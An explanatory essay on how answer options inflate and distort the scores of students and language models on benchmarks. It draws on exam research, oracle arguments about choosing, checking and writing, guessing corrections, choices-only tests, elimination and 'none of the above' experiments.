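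Choice and writing scores can be perfectly correlated even when one is much higher than the other. If four students score 90, 80, 70 and 60 when they choose answers and 50, 40, 30 and 20 when they write them, the correlation is 1, but each student scores 40 points lower in writing. Breuer and colleagues found that people scored higher on choice tests by 0.65 standard deviations on average, enough to lift an average student above about three-quarters of the others. In the 39 cases where they had both the size of this gap and the correlation between the scores, the two were unrelated (−0.03).

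### The same medical questions with and without options

In most comparisons of multiple-choice and short-answer questions, either the same people see each question twice or the two formats use different questions. Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023) avoided both problems in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test*. They took 100 questions from the US medical licensing exam, made a copy of each without options, and added both versions to an exam that usually counts towards medical students' grades. Each student got two of the questions with options and two others without, assigned at random.

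Physicians threw out 29 of the 100 questions as too ambiguous without options. For example, "What is the best next step in diagnosis?" has many defensible answers until a list of five laboratory tests shows what sort of answer the examiner wants. On the other 71 questions, students were right 80% of the time when they chose from options and 65% when they wrote their own answers. Blind guessing explains very little of the difference, since on average only 1% of students picked the least popular wrong option. In *A comparison of free-response and multiple-choice questions*, Procop, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) also found higher scores with options on all four questions they tried in an exam for pathologists.

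The students' results support the item-by-item reading much less strongly than the ranking of people. Across the 71 questions, the share of students who chose the correct answer correlated at 0.64 with the share who wrote it. The square of that is 0.41, so a question's difficulty in one format accounts for only about two-fifths of the variation in difficulty in the other. In one question that became very hard without options, the correct answer was that the patient needed no further testing. A student who has just read "What is the most appropriate next step in diagnosis?" is unlikely to think of that unless it is listed.

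Thirteen questions were easier without options. Researchers usually attribute this to a tempting wrong option, which seems right for the summary question from LongAudioSpan. Mee and colleagues found no clear support for this explanation, because the most popular wrong option was not significantly more popular on those 13 questions than on the rest. With only 13 questions, though, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

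### Recall and recognition

In psychology, recall means producing something from memory, and recognition means identifying it when it appears. Recognition is usually easier, which fits the exam results. One simple theory holds that people recall something by first generating candidates and then recognising the right one. If recall always worked this way, people could never recall a word that they would fail to recognise, and failing a choice test would be good evidence that a person could not have written the answer.

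Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson tested this in *Encoding Specificity and Retrieval Processes in Episodic Memory* (1973). Participants studied pairs of loosely related words, such as "ground" and "cold", and had to remember the second. Later the researchers gave them a closely related word, such as "hot", and asked them to write down what it brought to mind. Many wrote "cold". Participants then had to pick out the words they had written that were also on the study list, and they recognised only about a quarter of them. When they then saw the original partners, such as "ground", they recalled more than 60% of the studied words, including many they had failed to recognise minutes before.

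Tulving and Thomson concluded that a cue helps only if the person stored it together with the word. Participants had stored "cold" with "ground", not with "hot", even though "hot" is more closely related to it. They could see "ground" during recall, so the experiment doesn't show that people can write a word without a cue when they fail to recognise it. But it does show that recognition is not just an easier form of recall. Which one succeeds depends on the surrounding words, and adding a list of options to a question changes those words.

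### From people to models

The correlation between people's choice and writing scores comes from a population whose members learn in similar ways. Medical students read the same textbooks and see similar patients, and someone who neglects cardiology will do badly on it in either format. Hift cites a 1971 study in which students prepared in the same way whether or not they expected an essay exam, although later studies disagree about this. If students specialised in one format, the correlation could vanish or reverse. Suppose half a class practised only on questions with options and got 90% when choosing and 40% when writing, while the other half practised writing and got 60% and 70%. Across the class, higher choice scores would then go with lower writing scores.

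Models can specialise like this because developers choose their training data, which can include many multiple-choice exam questions. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, and this nearly doubled its accuracy on one benchmark compared with only prompting it to do so. What it learned could not have helped it answer a question in its own words.

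In Post and Junczys-Dowmunt's experiments, choice and writing scores rose together across translation systems that differed only in size, as they do across students who follow the same course, but not between two systems that had learned from different documents. Chandak and colleagues found that rankings of chat models changed when they removed the answer options. Several small commercial models, such as GPT-4.1 Nano, rose, while some open models fell, including one that had learned from the outputs of a stronger model. The researchers suggest this is because companies optimise commercial models for conversation, which is plausible, but they did not vary the training to test it.

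Hift's point about reasoning applies only partly to models. According to Chandak and colleagues, models typically try to solve a multiple-choice question before they turn to the options. If the model's answer is listed, the choice score roughly reflects what it would have written. If it isn't, the model tries again or goes through the options one by one. It can then tell from the options that its first answer was wrong, which it couldn't do if it had to write the answer without them.

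People and models may also differ in which task is harder for them. West and colleagues (2023) found in *The Generative AI Paradox* that GPT-4 often matched or beat people at producing answers but did worse than people at judging them. A relation between the two skills that holds for people may therefore not hold for models.

### Perfect choosers, checkers and writers

The logical argument is that anyone who can write a correct answer can also check one, and that being able to check answers is enough to choose between them. If that is right, a model that chooses wrongly cannot write the answer. The argument applies however the person or model learned.

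Chandak and colleagues examine such claims with oracles. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that solves one kind of problem without ever making a mistake. If someone who has an oracle for task X can use it to solve task Y, then X is at least as hard as Y. They define four:

| Oracle | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser | A question, one correct answer and some wrong ones | The correct answer |
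| Checker | A question and one answer | Whether the answer is correct |
| Writer | A question | A correct answer |
| Matcher | A question, an answer and a reference answer | Whether the two answers are equivalent |

Someone with a perfect checker can choose by running it on each option and picking the one it accepts, so this part of the argument is sound.

A perfect chooser cannot always check whether a single answer is correct, because it is defined only for cases where one option is correct. Suppose a tester with only a chooser wants to know whether a summary of the Ibrahim article is faithful, and pairs it with another that is certainly wrong. If the summary is faithful, the chooser returns it. But if it is unfaithful, both options are wrong and the chooser may return either, so the tester cannot conclude that a summary it returns is faithful.

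Chandak and colleagues do not discuss one way around these limits. The question "Is this summary faithful?" with the options "yes" and "no" always has exactly one correct option. A chooser that was perfect on every possible question could therefore also check answers, and so could an equally perfect writer, by writing "yes" or "no". The limits apply to an oracle that is perfect only on the original questions. That is the relevant case for a benchmark, which tests one set of questions in one form.

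The logical argument works when a question has exactly one correct answer. A model that always wrote that answer could also always choose it, by writing its own answer and comparing it with each option. To check "London" as the capital of France, it would write "Paris" and see that the two don't match. If the correct answer can be worded in several ways, the comparison also needs a way to tell whether two wordings give the same answer.

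The argument fails when a question has several correct answers. A device that always writes 11 in response to "Name a prime number above 10" is correct every time. But this doesn't help it choose between 97, which is prime, and 91, which is 7 × 13, so it may do no better than guessing on the choice test.

Writing something can even be trivial when no program can check it in every case. A computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, can be a single line that prints "hello". But in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose someone had such a program, H. They could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H outputs that D halts, and stops if H outputs that D runs forever. H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

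Chandak and colleagues also give an example about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. It is easy to write down two graphs that are not isomorphic, for instance by giving them different numbers of lines, but checking whether an arbitrary pair is isomorphic can take more work. The paper mistakenly calls this check NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. Nobody has shown that, and László Babai's algorithm for the check makes it unlikely, because it takes far less than exponential time. The halting example makes the same point without this claim.

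Checking can be easy even when there are many correct answers. Chandak and colleagues note that there are infinitely many odd numbers, and the last digit is enough to check any of them. Checking is hard when the line between correct and incorrect answers is complicated and the candidate lies close to it. Deciding whether the one-line "hello" program halts is no harder than writing it. The difficulty comes from having to handle any program someone else might supply.

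Similarly, a model can write a faithful summary of the Ibrahim article by copying the sentence about the missing winner. This takes little understanding, and the model can leave out any doubtful claim. A checker has to judge whatever claim it gets, which might be "Ibrahim's prize has cost him no more than $5m in the past five years". The article says that the prize is worth $5m and that there was no winner in four of those five years. Whether the claim follows depends on whether running the prize costs anything and whether Ibrahim pays for it himself.

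Copying helps only if a summary is judged on faithfulness alone. If it must also be short, readable and complete, fewer texts are good enough and writing one is harder. A model also may not copy even when it could. The models that Zahraei and colleagues tested could have copied each document's central claim, but they often softened or reversed it.

### Searching for an answer, and P versus NP

In principle, a perfect checker can also write, by trying one text after another until it finds a correct one. Chandak and colleagues calculate that if the texts are chosen at random, the expected number of attempts is the size of S divided by the size of A, where S is the set of all possible texts and A is the set of correct ones. S has to be finite, so there must be a limit on length. If one text in a thousand is correct, it takes a thousand attempts on average. If the only correct answer is a particular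 20-digit number, the average is 10²⁰.

A language model's drafts are much more likely to be correct than random texts, because the model concentrates its probability on plausible ones. If it writes a correct answer one time in ten, someone with a perfect checker needs ten drafts on average to find one. A writer can also work out an answer without searching. The question "What is 17 × 23?" has one correct answer, and multiplying the numbers gives 391 directly. The oracle argument applies only to someone who has a checker and nothing else, so it does not imply that every question with a single correct answer is hard to answer.

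The P versus NP question is, roughly, whether some problems can be solved only by a long search. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class in which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, a school may want to fit 40 exams into ten time slots so that no student has two at once. Checking a finished timetable is quick, but there are 10⁴⁰ possible timetables, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every school of every size. If P equals NP, such a method exists. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, but the question was still open in late 2026.

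Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, therefore go too far when they write that for many problems of this kind, finding a solution is "provably harder" than checking one. Chandak and colleagues make the claim conditional on P ≠ NP. For questions with exactly one correct answer, that condition may not be enough. In 1986 Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved that a fast method for problems with a single solution would yield a fast randomised method for every problem in NP. This is strong evidence that single-solution problems are hard, but the conclusion requires a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

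Knowing whether P equals NP would help little in understanding a trained model. The question is about how fast the work needed for the hardest problems of each size grows as the size increases without limit. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions, most of them short, and a model may have learned shortcuts that work on nearly all of them. A proof that P equals NP would show that a fast method exists, but not that any model has learned it. P versus NP also has no bearing on whether a model can name the capital of France, because a model that hasn't stored that fact can't work it out with any amount of computation.

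### What happens when the oracles make mistakes

Real models only approximate these oracles, and small errors can break relations that hold for perfect ones. A perfect checker, for example, would always choose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Suppose instead that a checker judges any given answer correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. On a question with four options, it judges all four correctly only 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. If it picks at random among the options it accepts, or among all four when it accepts none, it chooses the correct answer about 79% of the time. A model that compares its confidence in the four options may do better.

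Chandak and colleagues gave models of several sizes the same questions as choice tests, as checking tests, and as writing tests with no options. The models did clearly best on the choice tests. Their checking and writing scores were close together, and even the largest models scored around 60% on writing. But a model passed a checking question only if it accepted the correct option and rejected every wrong one. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question, a model that judged each option correctly 95% of the time would pass only 60% of ten-option questions if its errors were independent. The models may therefore have judged single answers quite accurately despite their low checking scores.

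A checker's mistakes are even more of a problem when someone uses it to produce answers. With a perfect checker, someone could find the capital of France by going through a list of the world's roughly 200 capitals. A checker that wrongly accepts 5% of false answers would accept about ten other capitals along with Paris. It would do well on a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, but nobody could use it to find the answer.

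A model that makes mistakes when writing answers can still be fairly good at checking answers from other sources. Suppose each question has one correct answer, the model writes it 60% of the time, and it checks a candidate by comparing it with its own answer. It accepts 60% of correct candidates and rejects nearly all wrong ones, as long as it rarely makes the same mistakes as their source. With equal numbers of correct and wrong candidates, it is right about 80% of the time. But if the candidates are its own answers and it always gives the same answer to a question, it accepts all of them, including the wrong ones. Similarly, most of the summarising models in FIB did worst at rejecting their own mistakes.

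A model that could check a candidate answer by writing its own first also may not do so. The oracle argument shows only that this procedure exists, and the model may instead respond to how plausible the candidate sounds.

### Facts, computations and matters of taste

How far either argument applies depends on the kind of question. Davidson and colleagues distinguish at least three kinds of gap between writing and checking, which they call factual, computational and aesthetic.

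In the factual case, a model must produce or confirm something it learned, such as the capital of France. Davidson and colleagues compare this to recall and recognition in people and add two reasons why models should find checking easier. A model generally has less to learn to separate true statements from false ones than to produce the true ones. Checking also usually takes a single "yes" or "no", while writing a name takes a series of tokens that all have to be right. If a name has five tokens and the model gets each right 90% of the time, it writes the whole name correctly only 59% of the time. In their own experiments, models that were taught invented facts learned to check them before they learned to write them.

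The computational case covers problems that a model has to work out, such as the exam timetable. Checking an answer to such a problem can be much easier than finding one, which is a reason to expect a large gap between choosing and writing. Yet in exams for people, the correlations between the two formats are highest in mathematics and physics. A correlation can be high even if everyone finds writing harder. Also, in a typical school physics problem, a student can't check an option such as "4.2 newtons" without calculating the force, so both formats involve almost the same work. But a student who can't solve an equation such as x³ − x = 24 can still substitute each option for x and find that 3 works.

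The aesthetic case concerns judgments of quality. Many people can tell that a passage of Shakespeare is brilliant but could never write one, and Davidson and colleagues cite evidence that models can prefer a stronger model's text to their own without being able to match it. The oracle argument barely applies here, because it assumes that every answer is definitely correct or incorrect, and readers disagree about which of two essays is better. The evidence from exams is also weakest here, with a correlation of only 0.46 between choice tests and essays. Summaries are partly an aesthetic case. Readers of the Ibrahim article can usually settle whether a summary is faithful by going back to the text, but they may never agree on which of two faithful summaries is better.

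## How answer options help a model that cannot answer unaided

A shop sells a jacket for $84 after a 30% discount. What was the original price? To write the answer, a model has to realise that $84 is 70% of the price and divide 84 by 0.7, which gives $120. Now suppose the test lists four options: $25.20, $58.80, $109.20 and $120. A model that can't do the division correctly still has several ways to pick $120:

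- It can guess, which works a quarter of the time.
- It can pick the odd one out, because $120 is the only price without cents. It doesn't need the question for this.
- It can eliminate options. The original price must be above $84, which leaves $109.20 and $120, so a guess now works half the time.
- It can work backwards by taking 30% off each option. This turns $109.20 into $76.44 and $120 into $84.
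- It can pick the nearest option. If it makes a slip in the division and gets $118, it can see that $118 isn't on the list and choose $120.

Only working backwards would also be possible without the list, because a model can try prices of its own. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that models did this on hard science problems with no options. One problem gave a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and multiplied runs of nearby primes until a product matched. The paper counts this as a shortcut because it skips the number theory the problem was meant to test. Depending on the model, such shortcuts produced 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers credited as correct. Removing the options therefore doesn't ensure that a model reasons as the tester intended. But the model did write the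 six primes unaided, so its answer is still good evidence of what it can write.

### Correcting for guessing

Blind guessing is the easiest of these effects to remove. Suppose a model knows a share a of the answers and guesses on the rest. With k options, it scores a + (1 − a)/k, and solving for a gives the usual correction:

a = (score − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A score of 80% with four options becomes (0.80 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 73%. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a test of what it calls training intuition, checked the formula by asking questions with 2, 3, 5 and 10 options. The formula fitted the scores of four models well, with an R² of at least 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit. This slightly overstates the fit, because the paper included the trivial case of a single option, where every model scores 100% and any value of *a* fits.

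The correction assumes that a model either can produce the answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that can never produce the price of the jacket but always rules out the two lowest options will score 50% on such questions. The formula turns this into 33%, the same as for a model that can produce a third of the answers and guesses at random on the others. So the options can still raise a corrected score by a lot.

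### Choosing without the question

A model may find the correct option without seeing the question if that option looks different from the others. Its score when it sees only the options is called choices-only accuracy. Chandak and colleagues tested how much the options can reveal by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose without the question. They trained it on a benchmark's training set, or on half of the test set if there was no training set, and then tested it on items it had not seen. The last column of the table gives their results after the correction for guessing.

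| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Choices-only accuracy (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag (everyday situations) | 25 | 93 | 91 |
| TruthfulQA v2 (misconceptions) | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate questions) | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25 | 39 | 19 |

GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of an older benchmark, HellaSwag, with questions selected partly to reduce this problem. Without the questions, prompted models did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the fine-tuned model did better than the 87% it scored on HellaSwag. To make MMLU harder, MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional distractors, which may have a recognisable style. A classifier that could spot six machine-written options and then guessed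 among the other four would already score 25%.

These figures show how much a model can learn from the options alone after training on many examples from the same benchmark. Ordinary models haven't had that training, and without it Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro instead of 41%. Chandak and colleagues also note that a model that sees the question may not use such clues. High choices-only accuracy after fine-tuning therefore shows that correct options can be told apart from wrong ones without the question, but not that a model's ordinary score depends on those differences.

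The answer options in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, can help a model that doesn't know the answer. Its creators designed the test for written answers and gave each question several similarly worded reference answers, so that graders could recognise more replies. In the multiple-choice version, these became options. One question asks whether water can be turned into wine. Three of the four options say yes: one because of miracles, one because Jesus did it, and one without a reason. If either of the specific answers were right, the general "yes" would be right too. Since only one option can be correct, a model can rule out both specific answers without knowing whether water can be turned into wine. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites an analysis in which a simple decision tree could reach almost 80% on TruthfulQA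 without the questions.

The creators responded with a version that has one true and one false answer per question, similar in length and format where possible. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B scored 83% on this version, so other clues must remain. According to *judging by the cover*, a University of Utah project page, 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. If negations occurred independently in the two answers of a pair, someone who picked the only answer that opens with one, and guessed when both or neither did, would be right about 60% of the time.

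*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* argues that models had not been using the flaw much, because capable models should have scored higher with the longer lists if the extra options had helped, but nearly all scored higher on the pairs. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because guessing also works better on pairs. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses on the rest would score 80% with two options and 68% with five. It could gain up to 12 points from clues in the longer list and still score no higher there. Models therefore probably didn't use the flaw very heavily, but the comparison can't rule out moderate use.

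### Ruling out wrong options

Choices-only accuracy also doesn't measure any help that depends on reading the question. To eliminate $58.80, a model has to know that the shop charged $84. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) devised a way to measure how much models gain from elimination. On QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long texts, they combined the 20 options from five questions about the same text into one list and had the model match each question with its answer. A model that recognises the correct answer should do as well as before, but one that picked an answer because the other three looked worse may now prefer an option from another question.

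All eleven text models scored lower with the pooled list than on the ordinary test. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest, dropped from 95.5% to 92.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest, dropped from 70.4% to 46.7%, so the gap between them grew from 25 points to 46. Eltahir and colleagues call the difference between a model's two scores its elimination credit, and conclude that weak models get more of it from multiple choice.

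The longer list and the matching task might have confused the models, so the researchers also replaced all the wrong options with correct answers to questions about other texts. The list was just as long, but every model did at least as well as in the ordinary test. The drop therefore came from plausible wrong options. A small part of the drop may be unfair to the models, since a check flagged 7.5% of the questions as having another acceptable answer in the pool. The drop also isn't direct evidence that models answer by elimination, because more plausible wrong options make choosing harder for any model that is unsure. In the pooled test, models still choose an answer rather than write one.

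### Reasoning before and after seeing the options

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown compared choosing an answer with writing one, using 27 models and 15 benchmarks. In the standard choice test, the model saw the question and options, reasoned, and chose. In the writing test, it saw only the question. In a two-stage test, it reasoned about the question alone, then saw the options and had to choose immediately. They also ran a test with options but no question, and versions in which "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

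To express how much the options help beyond blind guessing, they define exploitation, E. A_MC is the model's accuracy in the standard choice test, A_FT its accuracy in writing, and k the number of options:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

This is easier to understand when rearranged:

E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k]

The part in square brackets is the score of a model that chooses correctly whenever it can write the answer and guesses at random whenever it can't. Suppose a model scores 90% with four options and 60% without options. Random guessing would get it a quarter of the remaining 40%, for a total of 70%. Its actual score is 90%, so E is 0.20, meaning that it gets 20 questions in every 100 right only because of information in the options.

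All the models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher on the standard multiple-choice test than when writing answers, and the gap was even larger for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3, whose size is not public, must be an exception, because it wrote 77.3% of the answers correctly and so its gap can't exceed 22.7 points. With four options, its E can't exceed 0.17, but a low value for such a strong model may only mean that it had little room to improve. Reasoning models generally had higher values of E than other models, and the three reasoning models with the highest values each had fewer than 14 billion parameters.

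Picking the nearest option explains only part of how options help. It accounted for about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without them. The share was much higher for some small models without special training in reasoning, at 86% for Gemma 3 12B and 57% for Qwen2.5-7B. Clues in the options alone explain some of the rest. Qwen3-32B, one of the best models at choosing without the question, scored 13 points above chance. But almost every model still gained from having the question and options together after the researchers subtracted what it could get from the options alone. This gain is consistent with models eliminating options or working backwards from them, and with Chandak and colleagues' observation that models try again when their first answer isn't listed.

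Part of the gap may come from the grading. Raman and colleagues graded written answers with a program that compares numbers and formulas, which could mark "120 dollars" wrong when the expected answer was "120". Such errors inflate E. If the program had wrongly rejected 10 answers in every 100 in the example above, the true writing score would be 70% and E would be 0.125 instead of 0.20. But it would take far more errors than that to explain gaps of 30 to 40 points.

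When models reasoned only before they saw the options, their multiple-choice score remained a good proxy for how well they answered without options. This is to be expected, since a model that has already calculated $120 only has to find it on the list. Reasoning models usually start reasoning again once they see the options, so the researchers could run this two-stage test properly only on other models and on Qwen3, which lets users switch reasoning off. Some models were also bad at matching their own answer to an option. In *STEER-ME* (2025), an economics benchmark from the same group, GPT-4o sometimes wrote the right number and then chose an option that was at least 10% off. To allow for this, in part of their analysis Raman and colleagues counted a question as correct if the model got it right in either the test without options or the two-stage test.

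Wrong choices can mislead too, because the option a model picks often gives a false picture of the mistake it made, according to the conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*. For example, a tester who sees a model pick $58.80 for the jacket might wrongly conclude that it took 30% off $84 instead of dividing by 0.7.

### None of the above

If a tester replaces $120 with "none of the above", a model that has calculated the price can choose the new option because its answer is missing. A model that relies on elimination will probably choose $109.20. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this change usually cut the accuracy of 28 models by 30% to 50% on suitable MMLU questions, regardless of model size. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. When "none of the above" replaced a wrong option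 instead, scores stayed close to the originals.

The drop was smaller in mathematics, at 18% for college mathematics compared with 66% for business ethics. (The paper's abstract gives smaller figures for both, but the drop is still smaller in mathematics.) The researchers suggest that models calculate an answer first in mathematics, whereas in ethics they compare the options. If so, multiple-choice scores in mathematics should depend less on elimination. Yet Raman and colleagues found large gaps between choosing answers and writing them on a question set that included a lot of mathematics, so models must get other kinds of help there.

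The drop does not measure only how much a model relies on the options. Students do worse on such questions too, and in one study that Tam, Wu and colleagues cite, their average fell from 61% to 42%. Models may also tend to avoid "none of the above". When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on questions with this option, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% where "none of the above" was correct and fell from 64.1% to 54.7% where it was wrong. Its score on ordinary questions barely changed, so the training seems to have changed how often the model picked the option rather than what it knew.

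Removing the correct answer can also make another option defensible. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* replaced the correct answer in 100 medical questions with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked each question, only 68 remained in the test. Tam, Wu and colleagues mostly relied on GPT-4o to select suitable questions, and its judgments matched human ones 72.4% of the time in a sample, so some of the "wrong" answers in their study may have been reasonable.

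Raman and colleagues avoided one source of bias by making "none of the above" correct in only one of every k questions. With the question hidden, reasoning models still chose it 56% of the time, though it was correct only 25% of the time, and some of their reasoning treated the test as a trick question. With the question visible, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 was more selective. When none of the listed answers was correct, it chose "none of the above" 58% of the time and a wrong answer the other 42%. When a listed answer was correct, it chose "none of the above" 6% of the time.

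Models are even worse at noticing that the correct answer is missing when the list doesn't include "none of these" as an option. Eltahir and colleagues deleted two of the five correct answers from each pooled list and allowed models to reply "none". Seven of the eight open models still gave an answer to at least 87% of the questions whose correct answer had been deleted. In an ordinary multiple-choice format that listed "none of these" as an option, all eight models gave an answer to between 34% and 56% of the questions with no correct answer.

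### Harder distractors

Even if the distractors were harder to eliminate, a model could still find the answer by testing each option. If a tester replaced $25.20 and $58.80 in the jacket question with $112 and $118, the model could take 30% off each option and find that only $120 gives $84.

Raman and colleagues compared models' accuracy on MMLU and MMLU-Pro when the models saw only the answer options, correcting for the different number of options. Most models scored lower on MMLU-Pro, but two Mistral models scored higher. Reasoning models also scored higher on MMLU-Pro than other models did on MMLU. Later models may therefore be able to exploit answer options that earlier models could not.

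More distractors also mean more mistakes in the test. *BenchMarker* estimates that 7% of questions in MMLU and 17% in MMLU-Pro have an implausible distractor, and that 10% and 22% have more than one correct answer. One MMLU-Pro question asks how much an element's atomic number changes when it emits certain particles. The correct answer is "zero", but one of the added distractors is "does not change". A model that picks "does not change" is marked wrong even though its answer is correct, so a lower score on MMLU-Pro is not necessarily more accurate.

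### Does inferring the question count?

A model can sometimes choose the correct option without seeing the question by using relevant knowledge rather than a superficial clue. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models only the options from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA and examined their reasoning. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Given the options "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum", one model noted that trees are the only renewable resource, guessed that the question asked for one, and chose "trees". This required knowing which resources are renewable, which is presumably what the question tests.

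The researchers classified the strategies in 180 such pieces of reasoning on ARC. Some were superficial, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but models more often recalled facts, eliminated false statements or tried to guess the question. A guessed question had the same meaning as the real one 83% of the time when the model chose correctly, but only 9% of the time when it chose wrongly. *BenchMarker* also separates inferring the question from other ways of answering without it. Models could answer 83% of its TruthfulQA questions from the options alone, but this fell to 6% after excluding cases where a model had inferred the question.

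This evidence has two weaknesses. A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its choice, although it passed three standard checks, including one for whether it mentioned clues the researchers had planted. A model may also remember the question instead of inferring it. None of the guessed questions matched the originals word for word, but Balepur, Desai and Rudinger say they can't rule out that the models had seen the originals in training. This is a serious possibility for TruthfulQA, since *BenchMarker* found 47% of that benchmark's questions online.

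Even so, the study is a good reason not to dismiss a benchmark just because models can answer it without the questions. When models did have the question, any superficial clues they mentioned usually came after they had solved the problem, as an extra check. Where a clue really was the problem, it could sometimes be removed. One question asked whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which is one that releases heat. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

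The defence is much weaker when the test is meant to show what a model can write. A model that infers the question about renewable resources shows that it knows something about trees when it sees the word "trees", but to write an answer it would have to come up with an example itself. That is easy for renewable resources, so here the model's choice is probably a fair guide to what it could write. The choice is a much poorer guide when the answer is an obscure name that the model would recognise but not recall, or a price that it can check but not calculate.

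## How closely choice scores follow free-answer scores

Options help more on some questions than on others, so to measure how much they distort a whole benchmark's results, researchers have to give the same models the same questions with and without options. Choice scores usually overstate how many questions a model can answer without options, and they are a poor guide to which ones. They rank models well when the models differ greatly in strength, but much less well when the models are similar.

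### How much options raise the level

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. When Chandak and colleagues removed the options, accuracy fell by more than 20 points across the models they tested, and the best models got 60% right. Blind guessing among four options would add only 10 points to a score of 60%, so it can't explain a drop of that size. The comparison covered only questions that human annotators judged to have a single answer without the options, which rules out vague questions as the cause.

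The six chatbots in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* together got 86.9% of answers right with five options. Without options they got 70.2% to 71.1%, depending on which of three models graded the replies. Correcting for guessing lowers the five-option score only to about 84%. The options added about 16 points even though the researchers had tried to make elimination difficult, for instance by asking for wrong options with near-miss figures or facts credited to the wrong person.

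The six gaps ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 points for GPT-4o-mini. Those two gaps are not strictly comparable, because Gemini 3 Pro took a smaller test in four of the six languages, but Grok 4 took the full test and lost only 13 points. In the main part of the study, which lasted two weeks, four of the chatbots correctly answered more than 90% of questions about the day's news. Those questions were all multiple-choice, and the researchers treat the results as an upper bound on the accuracy users would get from open questions.

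The gap also depends on what a question asks. In *LongAudioSpan*, when five commercial models had to state an answer instead of choosing one, they lost almost half of their score on questions about when something happens. They lost very little on counting questions, because they were already bad at counting when they had options. Since the gap varies with both the model and the question, a tester can't convert a choice score into a free-answer score by subtracting a fixed amount.

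### When rankings change

Answer options change the order of two models only when they help the lower-scoring model more, and by more than the gap between the two. The six news chatbots kept their order, but some of their scores were far apart. Over the two weeks, Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% with options and GPT-4o-mini got 69.0%.

Chandak and colleagues compared how 17 models ranked with and without answer options on the filtered questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up without the options. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1 dropped considerably. On GPQA Diamond, WizardLM 2 and Llama-4 Scout dropped the most. Small changes in rank on GPQA Diamond mean little because the filtered version has only 126 questions, so a model that gets 60% of them right has a standard error of more than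 4 points. But some of the changes were statistically significant.

Rankings can change even more when the questions are about images. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven models that accept both images and text. They compared the choice ranking with the free-answer ranking using Kendall's τ, which counts pairs of models:

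τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Seven models make 21 pairs, so if 16 pairs have the same order in both rankings and 5 have the opposite order, τ is (16 − 5)/21, or 0.52. τ was 0.52 on HRBench-4K, a set of questions about high-resolution images, and 0.67 on V*Bench, which also uses high-resolution images. It was only 0.09 on A-OKVQA, which requires general knowledge, so knowing which of two models did better with options hardly helped predict which did better without them.

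One reason is that the choice rankings were themselves unstable. The researchers presented the same options in 48 layouts, with labels such as "A", "a" or "1", different punctuation after the label, and line breaks, commas or semicolons between the options. They also cancelled out the effect of option order. On A-OKVQA, changing the layout moved LLaVA-OV from second-last place to first and changed its accuracy by nearly 50 points. This is partly because of how models split text into tokens. Some models turn "(A" into a single token, so the plain "A" token they must reply with never appears in the question.

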